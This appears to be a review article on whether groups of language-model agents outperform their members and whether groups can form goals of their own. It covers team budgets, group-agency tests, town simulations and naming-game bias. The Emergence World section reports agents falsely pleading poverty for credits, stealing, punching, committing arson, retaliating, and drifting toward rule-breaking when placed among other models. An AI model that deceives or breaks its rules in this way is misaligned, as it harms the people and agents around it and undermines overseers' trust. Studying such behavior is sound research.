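# Do groups of language-model agents exceed or fall short of their members? The empirical evidence

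## What it means for a group of agents to exceed or fall short of its members

A language-model agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop. The model reads a description of its situation, takes an action such as searching the web, editing a file or messaging another program, and sees the result, repeating these steps until the task is complete. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as a model plus a "harness", the ordinary computer code that writes each prompt, runs the tools and tracks progress. A multi-agent system is two or more agents, each with its own memory, that share a task or an environment. Researchers have populated simulated towns with them, and companies run them in teams that write software. An agent that criticizes and rewrites its own draft still counts as one agent, because a single memory holds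 the whole exchange.

Whether a group of agents performs a task better or worse than its members would alone is a separate question from whether it ever pursues a goal that nobody gave them. A team can score far above every member while following its instructions exactly, and it could also drift into an aim of its own while doing its assigned work badly.

### How agents connect

Suppose four agents have to report on a company's finances. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares a lone agent with four ways of organizing such a team. In an independent team, each agent works alone and a final step combines the four reports. In this study, that step pasted the reports together without any vote or check, so that a gain could come only from working in parallel. In a centralized team, an orchestrator, itself an agent, divides and assigns the work and checks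 the results, and the workers don't communicate with one another. In a decentralized, or peer-to-peer, team, every agent reads what every other agent wrote, usually over several rounds of debate. A hybrid team has an orchestrator and also some direct messages between workers.

A lone agent keeps its whole history in one memory. Members of a team have to share what they find through messages, which take computing to write and read, and which leave things out. If every agent reads every other agent's messages, five agents do 20 readings per round and ten agents do 90. Kim and colleagues put the overhead, relative to a single agent, at 58 percent for independent teams, 263 percent for peer-to-peer teams, 285 percent for teams with an orchestrator and 515 percent for hybrids. A team's coordination cost is the total computing, time and information it loses in this way. A team does better than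 a lone agent only if the gains from working together exceed that cost.

### What to compare a team's score with

"Better than its members" can mean several things, and a small invented example separates them. Three agents answer the same ten questions.

| Agent | Questions 1–4 | 5 | 6–7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | 7 |
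| B | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | wrong | 6 |
| C | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | wrong | 5 |

The average member scores 6 and the best member 7. In research on human groups, a group shows weak synergy when it beats the average of its members working alone, and strong synergy when it beats the best of them (Meslec, Curşeu and colleagues, 2014, *When None of Us Perform Better than All of Us Together*). According to *Decision Rules and Group Rationality*, the distinction comes from the psychologist James Larson, who also required the gain to result from the members' interaction. Weak synergy is a low bar, since asking one of the three agents at random gives an expected score of 6.

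The review *Collective intelligence in teams* reserves the term "strong synergy" for teams that do better than their best individual. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), who apply the term to language models in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, also count teams that only match that individual. Their looser definition is more useful for asking whether a team wastes its best member's ability. Usage elsewhere is even looser, and Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, want to tie both "synergy" and "emergence" to a statistical definition.

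A majority vote among the three agents does worse than the average member. The vote gets only the first five questions right, because those are the only ones that at least two agents answer correctly. Agent A is right on questions 6 and 7, B on question 8, and C on question 9, but each time the other two are wrong and outvote the one that is right.

At least one of the three agents has the right answer on nine of the ten questions, so somebody who always knew which agent to believe would score 9. Pappu and colleagues use this figure, the at-least-one-correct bound, as an upper bound. Suppose the three agents discuss their answers and score 8. The team's score is then 14 percent above its best member's 7 but 11 percent below the bound, so a reported percentage means little without its baseline. For instance, the gaps of 6.3 to 41.1 percent that Pappu and colleagues report on test sets for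 language models are measured from the at-least-one-correct bound, not from the best member. A discussion can also score above the bound, because the agents might work out the answer to question 10, which none of them had at first.

In the quiz, all three agents see the same questions. In many real tasks, members hold different facts, so comparing the team with any one member favors the team. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), a proposal for fair comparisons between teams and single agents, gives an extreme case. Three agents each hold one random digit, 0 or 1, and must determine whether the sum is odd. One agent, or two that pool their digits, can only guess, but all three together can work out the answer. The team therefore scores 100 percent and its best member 50 percent. A single agent given all three digits would also score 100 percent. Psychologists use the term "hidden profile"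 for tasks in which members can find the right answer only by sharing facts that each alone holds. The natural comparison for such tasks is a single agent with all the facts.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, argue that a team passing messages can never, in principle, do better than one agent that holds all the information. Because the messages are derived from that information, the lone agent could write the same messages to itself, apply the team's rule to them, and reach the same answer just as often. It could also use the information in a better way, if one exists. In information theory, this is written I(Y;C) ≥ I(Y;M), which means that the messages M cannot carry more information about the right answer Y than the full context C from which they derive.

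The guarantee assumes an ideal reader. Real models lose track of details in long or cluttered texts, and Tran and Kiela accept that a team may then recover more information than a single agent that reads badly. They compared single agents with teams on questions that require combining several facts, with equal budgets for intermediate reasoning. The single agent was best, or statistically tied for best, at every budget except the smallest, which was too small for useful reasoning.

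### Teams and budgets

Equal budgets matter because teams cost more. K agents that talk for T rounds make about K × T calls to the model where one agent makes a single call, and a model does better with more calls even if it communicates with nobody. The simplest way to use them is to ask the same model several times and take the commonest answer, a method called self-consistency. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi splits a team's apparent gain accordingly:

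team − single answer = (team − best lone system on the team's budget) + (best lone system on the team's budget − single answer)

Only the first bracket concerns teamwork. In practice nobody knows the best possible lone system, so researchers use a vote over repeated answers as a substitute. Across 14 pairings of model and test set in a study by Choi and colleagues, a single answer was right 67.0 percent of the time on average, a debate among five agents 71.5 percent and a vote over five answers 74.7 percent. The debate therefore scored 4.5 points higher than a single answer but about 3 points lower than the vote. The vote also took less computation, since it used the debaters' opening answers, written before any of them had read the others.

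The group and the lone system need not have exactly equal budgets. A lone system that does as well as the group on the same budget or a smaller one is enough to show that teamwork added nothing. To show that teamwork helped, the group must beat a lone system whose budget was at least as large. The budget includes the tokens (fragments of text) that models read as well as those they write. If a question and an answer are about equally long, a debate among five agents over two rounds uses as many tokens as 20 separate answers, whereas counting only the answers that the debaters write would give 10.

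Budgets can also be measured in different ways. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists reasoning tokens, total tokens, money, elapsed time, number of separate attempts and use of outside tools. A team that works in parallel may finish sooner than a single agent but use more tokens. Kim and colleagues matched the total number of steps, so their lone agent got more steps than any one member of a team, while Tran and Kiela matched only the reasoning tokens.

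When teams and single agents get equal computing budgets, the team's advantage tends to shrink, though studies disagree about whether any remains. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited nine published studies and found 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single answer; in 53 of them, the lead vanished once the lone model could sample several answers. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team and a single agent with the same number of model calls ended 1.5 points apart, well within the noise, and a team with two to three times the computing only tied the single agent. In *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026), however, debate beat self-consistency by 1.3 points with comparable computing on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test. Mixture-of-agents, in which models read one another's answers and combine them in layers,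 beat it by 2.7. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran both methods on the same test with one open model and found no gain from either. Differences this small could easily depend on the models. Part of the 2.7-point gain may also come from mixing models, in which case the fair comparison is a vote among those same models working separately.

Some tasks come with a checker, such as a test suite for a program. A lone model can then make k attempts and keep the best one, and this best-of-k score is the hardest of these comparisons for a team to beat. If each attempt independently succeeds 30 percent of the time, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 percent. Without a checker, a vote that needs three of the five to agree on the right answer would succeed only 16 percent of the time. Real attempts by one model tend to fail on the same questions, so the gain is usually smaller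 than this. In the quiz, best-of-three with an answer key gives 9, the same as the at-least-one-correct bound. To show that sharing findings helps a team of programming agents, a study has to compare the team with best-of-k.

### Goals that belong to the group

Performance is only one respect in which a group can differ from its members. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes AI agents along four dimensions: autonomy, or how far a system acts without outside direction; efficacy, or how much it can change its surroundings and how much those surroundings matter; goal complexity, or how well it can break an aim into parts and balance them; and generality, or the range of tasks it can handle. On scales from 0 to 5, a Waymo self-driving car gets 4 for the first three and 2 for generality. The paper rates single systems, but the same dimensions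 can describe a team. Ten agents with different tools may exceed each member in efficacy, because together they can change more of the world, but fall short in autonomy, because they stop more often to ask a person to settle their disagreements.

Whether a group has a goal of its own is a separate question. Many collections of agents are mere aggregates, fully described by what each agent does separately. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have given the best-known account of what more a group needs. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) describes an agent of any kind as having states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like things to be, and a capacity to act on the two together. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) notes that List and Pettit's 2011 book treats these conditions as necessary and jointly sufficient.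 Companies, courts and states can meet them. Pedestrians who happen to be on the same street do not, and according to List, neither do striking workers, who act together while the agency remains with each of them. A team of language-model agents might keep its picture of the situation on a shared task board and its aim in a shared plan, but acting on them as a group is the harder condition to meet.

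List takes group agents literally because he thinks we need them to explain how groups behave. Economists, for example, cannot make sense of what firms do without treating them as pursuing profit, and if we need a property to explain how something behaves, we have a provisional reason to think it is real. Under a related test from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, anything counts as an agent if treating it as one yields many useful predictions. List thinks passing that test is good evidence of agency but does not by itself make something an agent.

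A group can act on a judgment that none of its members holds. Suppose three agents must decide whether to release a program, and the rule is to release it only if it is well tested, secure and fast. One agent doubts the testing, another the security and another the speed, and each accepts the other two points. All three would therefore vote against release if asked directly. If they vote on each point separately, however, every point passes two to one and the program is released. This result comes from the voting procedure and does not yet give the group a goal. Critics of List and Pettit add that members can vote strategically. If the agent that doubts the testing also votes against the security, the security point fails and the program is not released. One member's aim then explains the outcome, and talk of the group's judgment adds nothing.

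Evidence can settle this account if we ask four questions. For example, six coding agents might each be told to fix one bug in the same program, then begin maintaining a shared set of automated tests that none of their instructions mentioned.

1. Was the aim absent from the members' instructions? Instructions include whatever an orchestrator wrote as well as what a person wrote. Training is a less visible source. Six copies of one model may each have a habit of protecting tests, and the group is then an aggregate with a common habit. Running each agent alone on its own bug would show whether the habit needs the group at all.

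2. Does the aim outlast changes of membership? Companies keep their aims while staff come and go. An experimenter can replace the six agents one at a time with fresh copies that have no memory of the earlier work. If concern for the tests disappears along with two particular agents, it was theirs. If it persists, it matters how the newcomers acquire it, because a note in a shared file that tells them to keep the tests passing works much like an instruction, even though another agent wrote it.

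3. Do members give up their own tasks for it? An agent that protects the tests because its own repair depends on them is doing its job. It is more telling if an agent leaves its bug unrepaired in order to restore a test that matters only to the others. Carelessness can produce the same outcome, so an observer needs the execution trace, the full record of what the agents wrote and did, to see whether the agent set its own work aside on purpose.

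4. Does assuming a group goal predict behavior better than the members' instructions do? The instructions suggest that each agent will stop once its bug is gone. A group goal suggests that agents will go on working until all the tests pass, and that they will rebuild the tests if someone deletes them. An experimenter can write down both predictions, delete the tests and watch. If the two accounts predict equally well, the one that relies on the instructions is enough.

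These questions can have different answers for the same case. Agents that agree on a plan of their own during a single run, and drop their assigned work to carry it out, have an aim that nobody gave them and have given up something for it. If the plan disappears when the run ends or the agents change, it was a joint project, like a strike, rather than a lasting aim like that of a firm.

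## Simulated towns and game worlds

Designers of simulated towns and game worlds give each agent a character, let the agents run for hours or days, and record what they do. The agents have no common test to pass, so these simulations provide little evidence on whether groups perform better than their members. They are mainly useful for studying whether a group comes to have goals of its own, because a plan that nobody assigned is most likely to appear when agents have plenty of time and no fixed task.

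### Smallville

The best-known simulated town is Smallville, a cartoon village in the style of the video game *The Sims*, described in *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023). Its 25 inhabitants all ran on GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. Each had a one-paragraph biography covering its job, habits and relationships.

The main difficulty was memory. Two days of village life produce far more text than the model could read before each action, so the program had to choose what to show it. Every agent has a memory store, a list in plain English of what it has noticed and done, with entries such as "Isabella Rodriguez is setting out the pastries." Whenever the agent has to act, the program scores every entry and shows the model as many of the top ones as will fit:

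score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency shrinks by half a percent for every game hour since the agent last used the memory. The model rates importance from 1 to 10 when the program stores the memory. It gave cleaning a room a 2 and asking a crush on a date an 8. Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the current situation. The program rescales all three to between 0 and 1, so an old memory can outrank a newer one if it is important and relevant.

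The agent also reflects two or three times a game day, once enough important events have accumulated. The program gives the model the agent's latest 100 memories, asks which general questions it could answer from them, retrieves the memories relevant to each question, and asks for conclusions, which it stores as new memories. When an agent called Klaus had only raw observations and was asked which acquaintance it would spend an hour with, it named a dorm neighbor it kept passing in the corridor. With reflection, it named Maria, who shared its interest in research.

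Planning keeps an agent's behavior consistent. The model drafts the agent's day in five to eight blocks, then splits these into hours and finally into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. Without a plan, Klaus would eat lunch at noon, at 12:30 and again at 1. An agent follows its plan until it notices something that the model decides is worth reacting to. When two agents talk, the model writes each one's lines from that agent's memories of the other.

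The designers planted two pieces of news in the town. They added to Isabella's memory an intention to hold a Valentine's Day party at the café where it works, and to Sam's memory that it was running for mayor. They ran the town for two game days without intervening, then interviewed all 25 agents. Thirteen, including Isabella, knew about the party, and eight, including Sam, knew about the candidacy. Park and colleagues traced each of the other agents' answers to the conversation in which the agent had heard the news. The election experiment measured only who had heard of the candidacy, not how anyone voted.

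Twelve agents heard about Isabella's party, and five came. Of the other seven, three cited other commitments, and four said they were interested when asked but had not planned to go. The share of agent pairs that knew of each other rose from 0.167 to 0.74, or from about 50 of the 300 possible pairs to 222.

In 2023 it was newsworthy that agents could pass on an invitation, remember it and turn up at the right time. But the party is weak evidence of a collective goal on all four of the questions set out earlier. The goal was written into the instructions of one member, Isabella. Nobody tested whether it would survive Isabella's removal, though without Isabella there would have been no invitations. Guests gave up little for it, and Rajiv, a painter, stayed away to work on an upcoming show. Isabella's wish for a party and its friends' tendency to accept invitations are enough to predict everything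 that happened. Even Maria's invitation to Klaus began with a crush that the designers had written into Maria's biography.

Another observation was unplanned. Other agents kept suggesting additions to the party, such as a Shakespeare reading or a networking event. Isabella rarely refused, and over time its own stated interests moved toward theirs. Park and colleagues suspect that this comes from the training that makes chatbots polite and cooperative. If so, each agent was already pliable, and the group only supplied suggestions for it to accept.

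Park and colleagues' controlled comparison tested only individual agents. One hundred people ranked interview answers by believability, and agents with the full architecture beat versions without reflection, planning or memory. All of these versions drew on memories from the same finished run, so the comparison can't show how the town would have developed without one of these components. They also did not claim that the town had a will of its own. They liken their agents to animated Disney characters and disclaim any "genuine agency".

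### Project Sid

A year later the company Altera moved the idea into Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials, craft tools and build. In *Project Sid*, Ahn, Becker and colleagues (2024) report simulations of 10 to more than 1,000 agents. Runs above 1,000 overloaded the game server and left agents sporadically unresponsive, so the largest run they analyzed had 500 agents.

The architecture, PIANO, addresses mismatches between what an agent says and what it does, which Smallville largely avoided by letting agents do one thing at a time. If a program calls the model separately for speech and for action, an agent asked for a pickaxe may answer "Sure thing!" and go exploring instead, and the agent that asked may then try to mine with a pickaxe it doesn't have. PIANO runs about ten modules at the same time, including ones for memory, goals, social awareness, speech and movement,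 and these modules share one record of the agent's state. A central controller reads a filtered summary of that record and makes a single decision, which conditions both the agent's speech and its actions.

Two of the project's results bear on whether the group exceeds its members. In one, 49 agents together collected about 320 different kinds of item in four hours, roughly a third of all those in the game and far more than the average agent collected. However, these agents started too far apart to meet, so the total only pools what 49 agents found separately. In the other, 50 agents mixed freely for four hours, and Ahn and colleagues compared how likeable each agent was, according to its written character, with how likeable its acquaintances thought it was. The correlation was 0.65 for agents judged by at least one acquaintance and 0.91 for those judged by at least eleven. Gossip might explain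 this, but so might averaging, as Ahn and colleagues acknowledge. Individual errors cancel out when there are many judges, even if the judges have no contact with each other.

#### Roles

Ahn and colleagues placed 30 agents with identical personalities in a village for 20 minutes and let each set itself a new subgoal every few seconds. Another language model then assigned each agent a role based on its subgoals. The agents became farmers, miners, engineers, guards and explorers, and their actions matched their roles. Farmers gathered seeds, for example, and guards crafted fences. When the researchers removed the modules that let agents form impressions of one another, the agents took on similar roles and did not keep them.

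This ablation is the project's best evidence for an effect of the group, since thirty agents divided the labor only when they knew about one another. But the prompts account for much of the result. Every agent had the same written goal of creating an efficient village, and the designers told it to pick a subgoal based on what others were doing and to keep that subgoal until it achieved it. Strategists appeared when the designers changed the common goal to a military village, and curators appeared when they changed it to an artistic one. Ahn and colleagues did not report whether villages with specialists gathered more than villages without them.

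#### Taxes

In the tax experiment, 25 agents lived under a written constitution that required them to put 20 percent of their belongings in a community chest at regular intervals. Three more agents campaigned for higher or lower taxes. An election manager turned the public's comments into amendments, held a vote and rewrote the constitution halfway through. Before the vote, agents paid about 20 percent. In a run with anti-tax campaigners, the legal rate fell to between 5 and 10 percent and payments fell to 9 percent. Payments rose with pro-tax campaigners.

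Ahn and colleagues ran each condition four times and included two controls. When they froze the constitution, payments stayed the same whatever the campaigners argued, so the written law, rather than persuasion, changed what agents paid. When they removed the social, goal and grounding modules, payments rose under both kinds of campaign. But the designers had supplied the campaigners' positions, telling an anti-tax campaigner that the rate "should be around 5-10%", which is where the law ended up. They did not run a version without campaigners, which would have shown what the other agents wanted by themselves.

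#### Religion

The religion experiment scattered 500 agents across six towns and the countryside and made 20 of them priests of Pastafarianism, a real-world parody religion devoted to a Flying Spaghetti Monster. The priests were told to convert as many others as possible. The number of converts was still growing after two hours, and the religion spread to other towns as priests and converts traveled.

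The measure behind that growth is crude. An agent counted as a convert once it had used the word "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster", presumably even if it was turning a priest down. Agents couldn't stop being converts, so the number could only rise. The experiment had one run and no version without priests. Ahn and colleagues also tracked themes they hadn't planted, such as pranks in one town and ecology in another. These differences between towns are more suggestive, but the agents' random personalities could have produced them.

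In the three experiments, the village's purpose, the tax positions and the faith were all in at least one agent's instructions. The amended constitution lasted, but only as a new instruction that the program gave to every agent. Agents gave up goods for the common chest because the law required it. Nobody replaced members during a run. Ahn and colleagues concede that their agents lack robust drives of their own, such as survival or curiosity, and that models trained on human writing cannot show how a society first arrives at democracy or money.

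### Emergence World

Later simulations ran longer and gave agents more to lose. *Emergence World* (2026), by Akkil, Kokku and colleagues at the company Emergence AI, compares five towns that ran for 15 days. The towns differed in the language models behind their agents, whereas Smallville and Project Sid had each used one company's model.

Each town had ten agents, more than 40 locations and over 120 tools. Some tools worked only in certain places, so agents had to be at the town hall to vote, for example. Agents could read real news and search the internet. Their energy ran down constantly, and they died if it reached zero. They had to buy more energy with credits, which they earned mainly by persuading the others that they had achieved something. A proposal that 70 percent of agents supported took effect, and could amend the constitution, add a tool, or create or remove an agent. Agents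 could also punch one another, steal credits and set fire to buildings, though the rules forbade all of this.

All five towns had the same ten roles, rules and starting resources. Four towns each ran on a single model, and the fifth mixed the four models, with three agents on Gemini, three on Grok, two on Claude and two on GPT-5-mini.

| Town | Alive after 15 days | Violations per 100 actions | Votes in favor | New articles in the constitution | Proven false pleas of poverty |
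|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 98% | 32 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 5.3 | 55–85% | 12 | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 4.6 | high, few votes | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0.4 | no votes | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 0.04–4.2, by model | near 55% | 15 | 7 |

The Claude town passed a dozen measures on its first day and had no recorded crimes. It was also the worst for one kind of lying, in which agents begged for credits and falsely claimed to have none left. All the agents in the Gemini town survived two weeks of theft and arson. The Grok agents began fighting within hours, and all were dead within four days, after 183 crimes by the count in Fortune (2026). The GPT-5-mini agents were mostly peaceful but also died. Agents could die only by running out of energy or by a vote, and this town never voted, so they must have run out of energy.

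The prompts encouraged much of this behavior. The constitution made voting a civic duty from the start. On the first day in the Claude town, an agent called Flora proposed a tax on inactivity, but its role description already called for an economy that punishes inaction and suggested taxes as one means. The designers had told Anchor, the town's "conflict mediator", to manufacture conflict, and Blackbox, an intelligence specialist, to take what it could. All agents read that punching and intimidating others would raise their influence, a need they had to keep replenishing, and then that violence was criminal. Because the four models received the same prompts, the large differences in how they responded come from the models.

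#### The same model in different company

Akkil and colleagues' most important claim is that a model's behavior depends on the agents around it. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6 percent of their actions in their own town and 0.4 percent in the mixed town. Gemini's rate fell from 5.3 to 4.2 percent, Claude's rose from zero to 0.04 percent, and GPT-5-mini's barely changed. They call this normative drift and conclude that safety tests on a model in isolation can miss how it will act among other agents.

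The Grok comparison is weaker than it looks because Grok's roles changed along with the models around it. Grok played all ten roles in its own town but only three (a scientist, an engineer and Blackbox) in the mixed town. There, Gemini played Anchor and Flora, two of the three agents that had started the fighting in the Grok town. Some of the tenfold drop may therefore come from giving Grok quieter roles.

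One of the Claude agents, Kade, allows a cleaner comparison because it had the same role and model in both towns. In the Claude town, Kade broke no rules in 1,826 actions. In the mixed town, it broke rules three times in 4,122 actions, each time against Flora, which had twice burned down Kade's home. These counts are so small that an agent with a constant rate of 3 violations in 4,122 actions would get through 1,826 actions without one about a quarter of the time. The circumstances are more convincing than the counts, since Kade was plainly retaliating and nobody in the Claude town had given it anything to retaliate against.

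The mixed town was not a mere aggregate of its agents, because nobody could have predicted what Kade did from a run of Kade alone. But agents that react to one another can still pursue separate goals, and Kade's revenge served no goal that the town's agents shared.

The mixed town also produced the best candidate for a group plan in any of these simulations. After most of the members had died, the survivors approved a proposal to create a new agent called Lux. The town hall program marked the proposal as carried out, but no new agent appeared. The survivors still spent several days preparing for Lux. They adopted a welcome procedure, committed to restoring the town's founding history, and published a letter explaining that a fourth member would let the group cope with an unreliable one, a standard result about networks of computers.

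None of the ten role descriptions includes recruiting new members, so that aim looks like the town's own. Checking whether the survivors neglected their assigned roles for it would require reading the logs, which Akkil and colleagues have released. No newcomer joined, so nobody knows whether the plan would have lasted after the agents that made it were gone. Individual motives explain the plan nearly as well, since each survivor wanted to stay alive and would have been safer with another ally. The plan resembles a joint project more than the standing aim of an institution.

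The rest of Emergence World answers the other three questions no better. No town gained a member, so the runs didn't test whether an aim survives newcomers. The Claude agents falsely claimed to be poor, which suggests that even the most orderly town was full of members acting in their own interest. Akkil and colleagues chose their labels for the towns, such as "stable deliberative governance", after seeing how the runs ended, so the labels were not predictions.

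### Explanations that need no group

Planted aims are the most visible problem with these simulations, but not the only one. Language models are trained on many stories about villages, elections and feuds, and an agent placed in a village with a town hall can draw on them. In Smallville, one agent said that a neighbor named Adam Smith had written *The Wealth of Nations*. Human towns copy their institutions too, so imitation alone doesn't settle whether a behavior is collective. But ten copies of one model were trained on the same stories, so the Claude town's orderly government may be only a habit they share. The four single-model towns fit this reading well, and only the mixed town offers a way to separate the effect of the group from the effect of the model.

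A comparison with unconnected agents would help most. The result would be trivial for the Valentine's party, since nobody would hear of it, but informative for Emergence World. An experimenter could place each of the ten GPT-5-mini agents alone in an empty copy of the town and see whether it stays alive. If they all starve there too, the "collapse" was ten individual failures in the same place. The same test could show whether a lone Gemini agent sets fire to buildings. Project Sid's ablations, which cut off what agents knew of one another, come closest to such a control and produced its most informative result.

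These simulations are also rarely repeated, which is a problem because a small early event can change how a whole town develops. Smallville's results come from a single two-day run, which cost thousands of dollars, and Project Sid's religion result comes from a single run of two and a half hours. Akkil and colleagues ran each of their towns "several times" and report that each town's overall character was consistent, but they publish figures for only one run per town and warn against using them to rank the models. They also used the companies' cheaper models, so more capable versions might behave differently.

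A model's behavior may change over time. In *Predicting the Scale Limits of Social Mechanisms in Agent Societies*, Wu and Xiao (2026) had agents play a game where each could give money to a partner. The share that gave to a stranger rose from about 0.6 to 0.93 within days, although the model's name had not changed. The direction of an effect held up better than its size. Wu and Xiao also cite research in which previously reported collective phenomena vanished or reversed once the researchers enforced basic rules of validity.

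Two of the three towns come from companies with an interest in the result. Altera builds agents, and *Project Sid* presents its own as steps toward an "AI civilization". Fortune describes Emergence AI as an enterprise AI startup, and such a firm benefits if businesses worry about what agents do over weeks of unsupervised work. These interests are a reason to want independent replication, not to dismiss the findings. Both companies published their prompts, which lets outsiders see how much of the agents' behavior the companies had prompted.

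### From dozens of agents to a billion

What happens among 25 agents need not happen among 2,500. Wu and Xiao propose a way to predict which social mechanisms will survive growth before anyone pays for a large run. The effect E of a mechanism in a population of size N is a sum over the routes j by which it can influence a decision:

E(N) = Σ qⱼ(N) × Δⱼ(N) + interactions

Here q is the share of decisions the route reaches, and Δ is how much it changes those decisions. For gossip, q is the share of decisions in which an agent has heard something about its partner, and Δ is how much that changes what the agent does.

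Wu and Xiao first tested gossip on simple simulated agents that follow fixed rules, where a victim of bad treatment told four others about it. As the population grew from 10 to 1,000, the share of decisions that gossip reached fell from 0.75 to 0.013, and its effect on behavior shrank from −0.387 to −0.007. Dividing effect by reach gives about −0.5 at both sizes, so the agents responded to gossip about as strongly in the larger population but rarely heard any. When Wu and Xiao replaced private gossip with a public record, reach stayed near 0.93 and the effect stayed at −0.48.

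Gossip fails at a population size proportional to the number of people each report reaches multiplied by how long they remember it, so doubling either one doubles that size. This rule failed its first test, in which agents could remember only 20 reports and new ones may have pushed out the old, but it held closely when agents could remember any number of reports. Cooperation that depends on meeting the same partner again collapsed between 20 and 40 agents because randomly matched partners stopped meeting often enough, while cooperation among fixed neighbors was unaffected at 100,000 agents.

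Reports of bad behavior also led to less punishment in a larger group of language-model agents. Wu and Xiao planted one agent that always behaved badly and let the others pass on reports. This led to ten punishments among 8 agents, some of them triggered by earlier punishments, but none in 945 decisions among 64 agents. The stated size of the population made a detectable difference when agents read both the number of others who had complained about a partner and a percentage, but not when they read only the number.

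The Smallville result may not hold in a larger town, because news of the party travels by word of mouth. It could hold if each agent that hears the news tells more than one other, since the share of agents who hear it then wouldn't shrink as the population grows. Park and colleagues ran only one size of town, so they didn't test this. Pastafarianism did spread among 500 agents, but it had 20 priests who kept promoting it. A written constitution like Project Sid's should work in a larger town more easily, because every agent receives it, as with a public record, but Ahn and colleagues tested theirs on only 25 taxpayers.

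*Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (Guan, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation of a billion agents. Running a large language model for each agent would cost far too much, so a small model trained to imitate the large one's answers made most of the decisions. The agents drew on 10,000 profiles from a real international survey, or 100,000 agents per profile. In the main experiment, each agent held one of three opinions on a statement (agree, neutral or disagree), and the best-connected fifth tried to influence the rest.

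The population's opinion shifted depending on both the statement and the starting opinions that the designers gave these influencers. When half the influencers started out agreeing that AI would cause mass unemployment and half started out neutral, the population moved toward agreement. With the same split on whether the Earth is flat, it moved toward disagreement, even though no influencer had started out disagreeing. The most likely cause is the language model's own view of the subject, learned in training.

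Five repeated runs of the flat-Earth case gave almost identical results, varying by less than a hundredth of a percent. Averaging over a billion agents should produce this consistency whether or not the small model's answers are right. Guan and colleagues checked those answers separately on 10,000 agents and found that replacing the large model partly or wholly with the small one made little difference to the trajectories.

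Agents also played a two-person game of trust, and the difference between young and old players became clearer as the population grew. Each game involves only two agents, so adding pairs makes the estimate of an average more precise without giving any agent more influence over the others. In the opinion experiment with a billion agents, the agents could only change their minds about one sentence. They could not propose a plan or refuse a task, so the group could not have developed a goal of its own at any size.

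## Experiments that look for properties only the group has

So much happens at once in a simulated town that it is hard to tell what the group contributed and what each agent would have done anyway. Other researchers have agents repeatedly choose a letter or a number, under rules simple enough that the researchers can also work out what each agent would do alone. These experiments look for properties that nobody would find by examining the members one at a time, such as a shared habit or a pattern of mutual adjustment. They provide little evidence about whether groups perform well.

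### The naming game

The naming game is a mathematical model of how a population can arrive at a common word with no dictionary and no leader. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, which *Science Advances* published in 2025, had language models play it. They set up populations of 24 agents, all running on the same model, and a program repeated these steps:

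1. Pick two agents at random and show each of them the same ten letters in a random order.
2. Have each agent choose a letter without seeing the other's choice.
3. If the letters match, give both agents 100 points. If they differ, take 50 points from both.
4. Add the game to each agent's memory, which holds the choices and payoffs of its last five games and nothing older.

The instructions describe a game between two players who each want as many points as possible, and they don't mention a population. An agent therefore has a reason to match its partner but not to care which letter the other 22 agents use.

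Most early games fail, because several letters are about equally common and agents keep meeting new partners. Then one letter becomes more common than the others, and soon every agent uses it. This happened with all four models in the study (Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet), and in further tests with 200 agents and with all 26 letters.

Much simpler agents can reach such agreement too. In the mathematical version, each agent is a list of words. When two agents match, both delete all their other words, and when they don't, the listener adds the speaker's word to its list. Populations that follow this rule converge much as the language models did. The models behaved almost as mechanically. In a version with only two letters, a Llama 3.1 agent whose first game had succeeded chose the same letter again 99.4 percent of the time, and one whose first game had failed switched 97.3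 percent of the time.

### Collective bias

Populations settled on some letters far more often than others, even though the letters are interchangeable, and the favorites differed from model to model. This is partly because individual agents have preferences. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, most picked A in their first game, and the population always settled on A.

Populations of Llama 3.1 agents also showed a bias that individual agents did not. With only Q and M to choose from, the populations favored M, but an agent with an empty memory chose M in 50.8 percent of 10,000 trials, too close to half to count as a preference.

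Flint Ashery and colleagues traced this bias by giving single agents different memories. An agent that had failed twice, first playing M against a partner's Q and then Q against a partner's M, chose M next 85 percent of the time. With the letters swapped, an agent that treated the letters alike would have chosen Q 85 percent of the time, but the real agent did so only 45 percent of the time. Such uneven responses brought the overall share of M to 56 percent by the third game. As more agents played M, more of them succeeded with it and then repeated it.

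A test that gives each agent an empty memory will therefore miss the bias, but a more thorough test of single agents will not. With two letters and a memory of five games, an agent can have only 1,365 histories. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by much the same group, recorded how four models respond to every possible memory. It then used these responses to simulate populations without calling the models again, and the results closely matched those from populations of real models. Collective bias appears only when agents interact, but it can be computed from how single agents respond to each history.

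Flint and colleagues tested eleven pairs of words, many of them socially charged, and found that interaction could strengthen or reverse a preference that individual agents already had, or create one where they had none. A single Llama agent leaned toward "straight" over "gay", but Llama populations of six or more favored "gay". With "her" and "his", individual agents from all four models had nearly the same tendencies, but Qwen and Phi populations settled on "her" while GPT-4o and Llama populations settled on "his".

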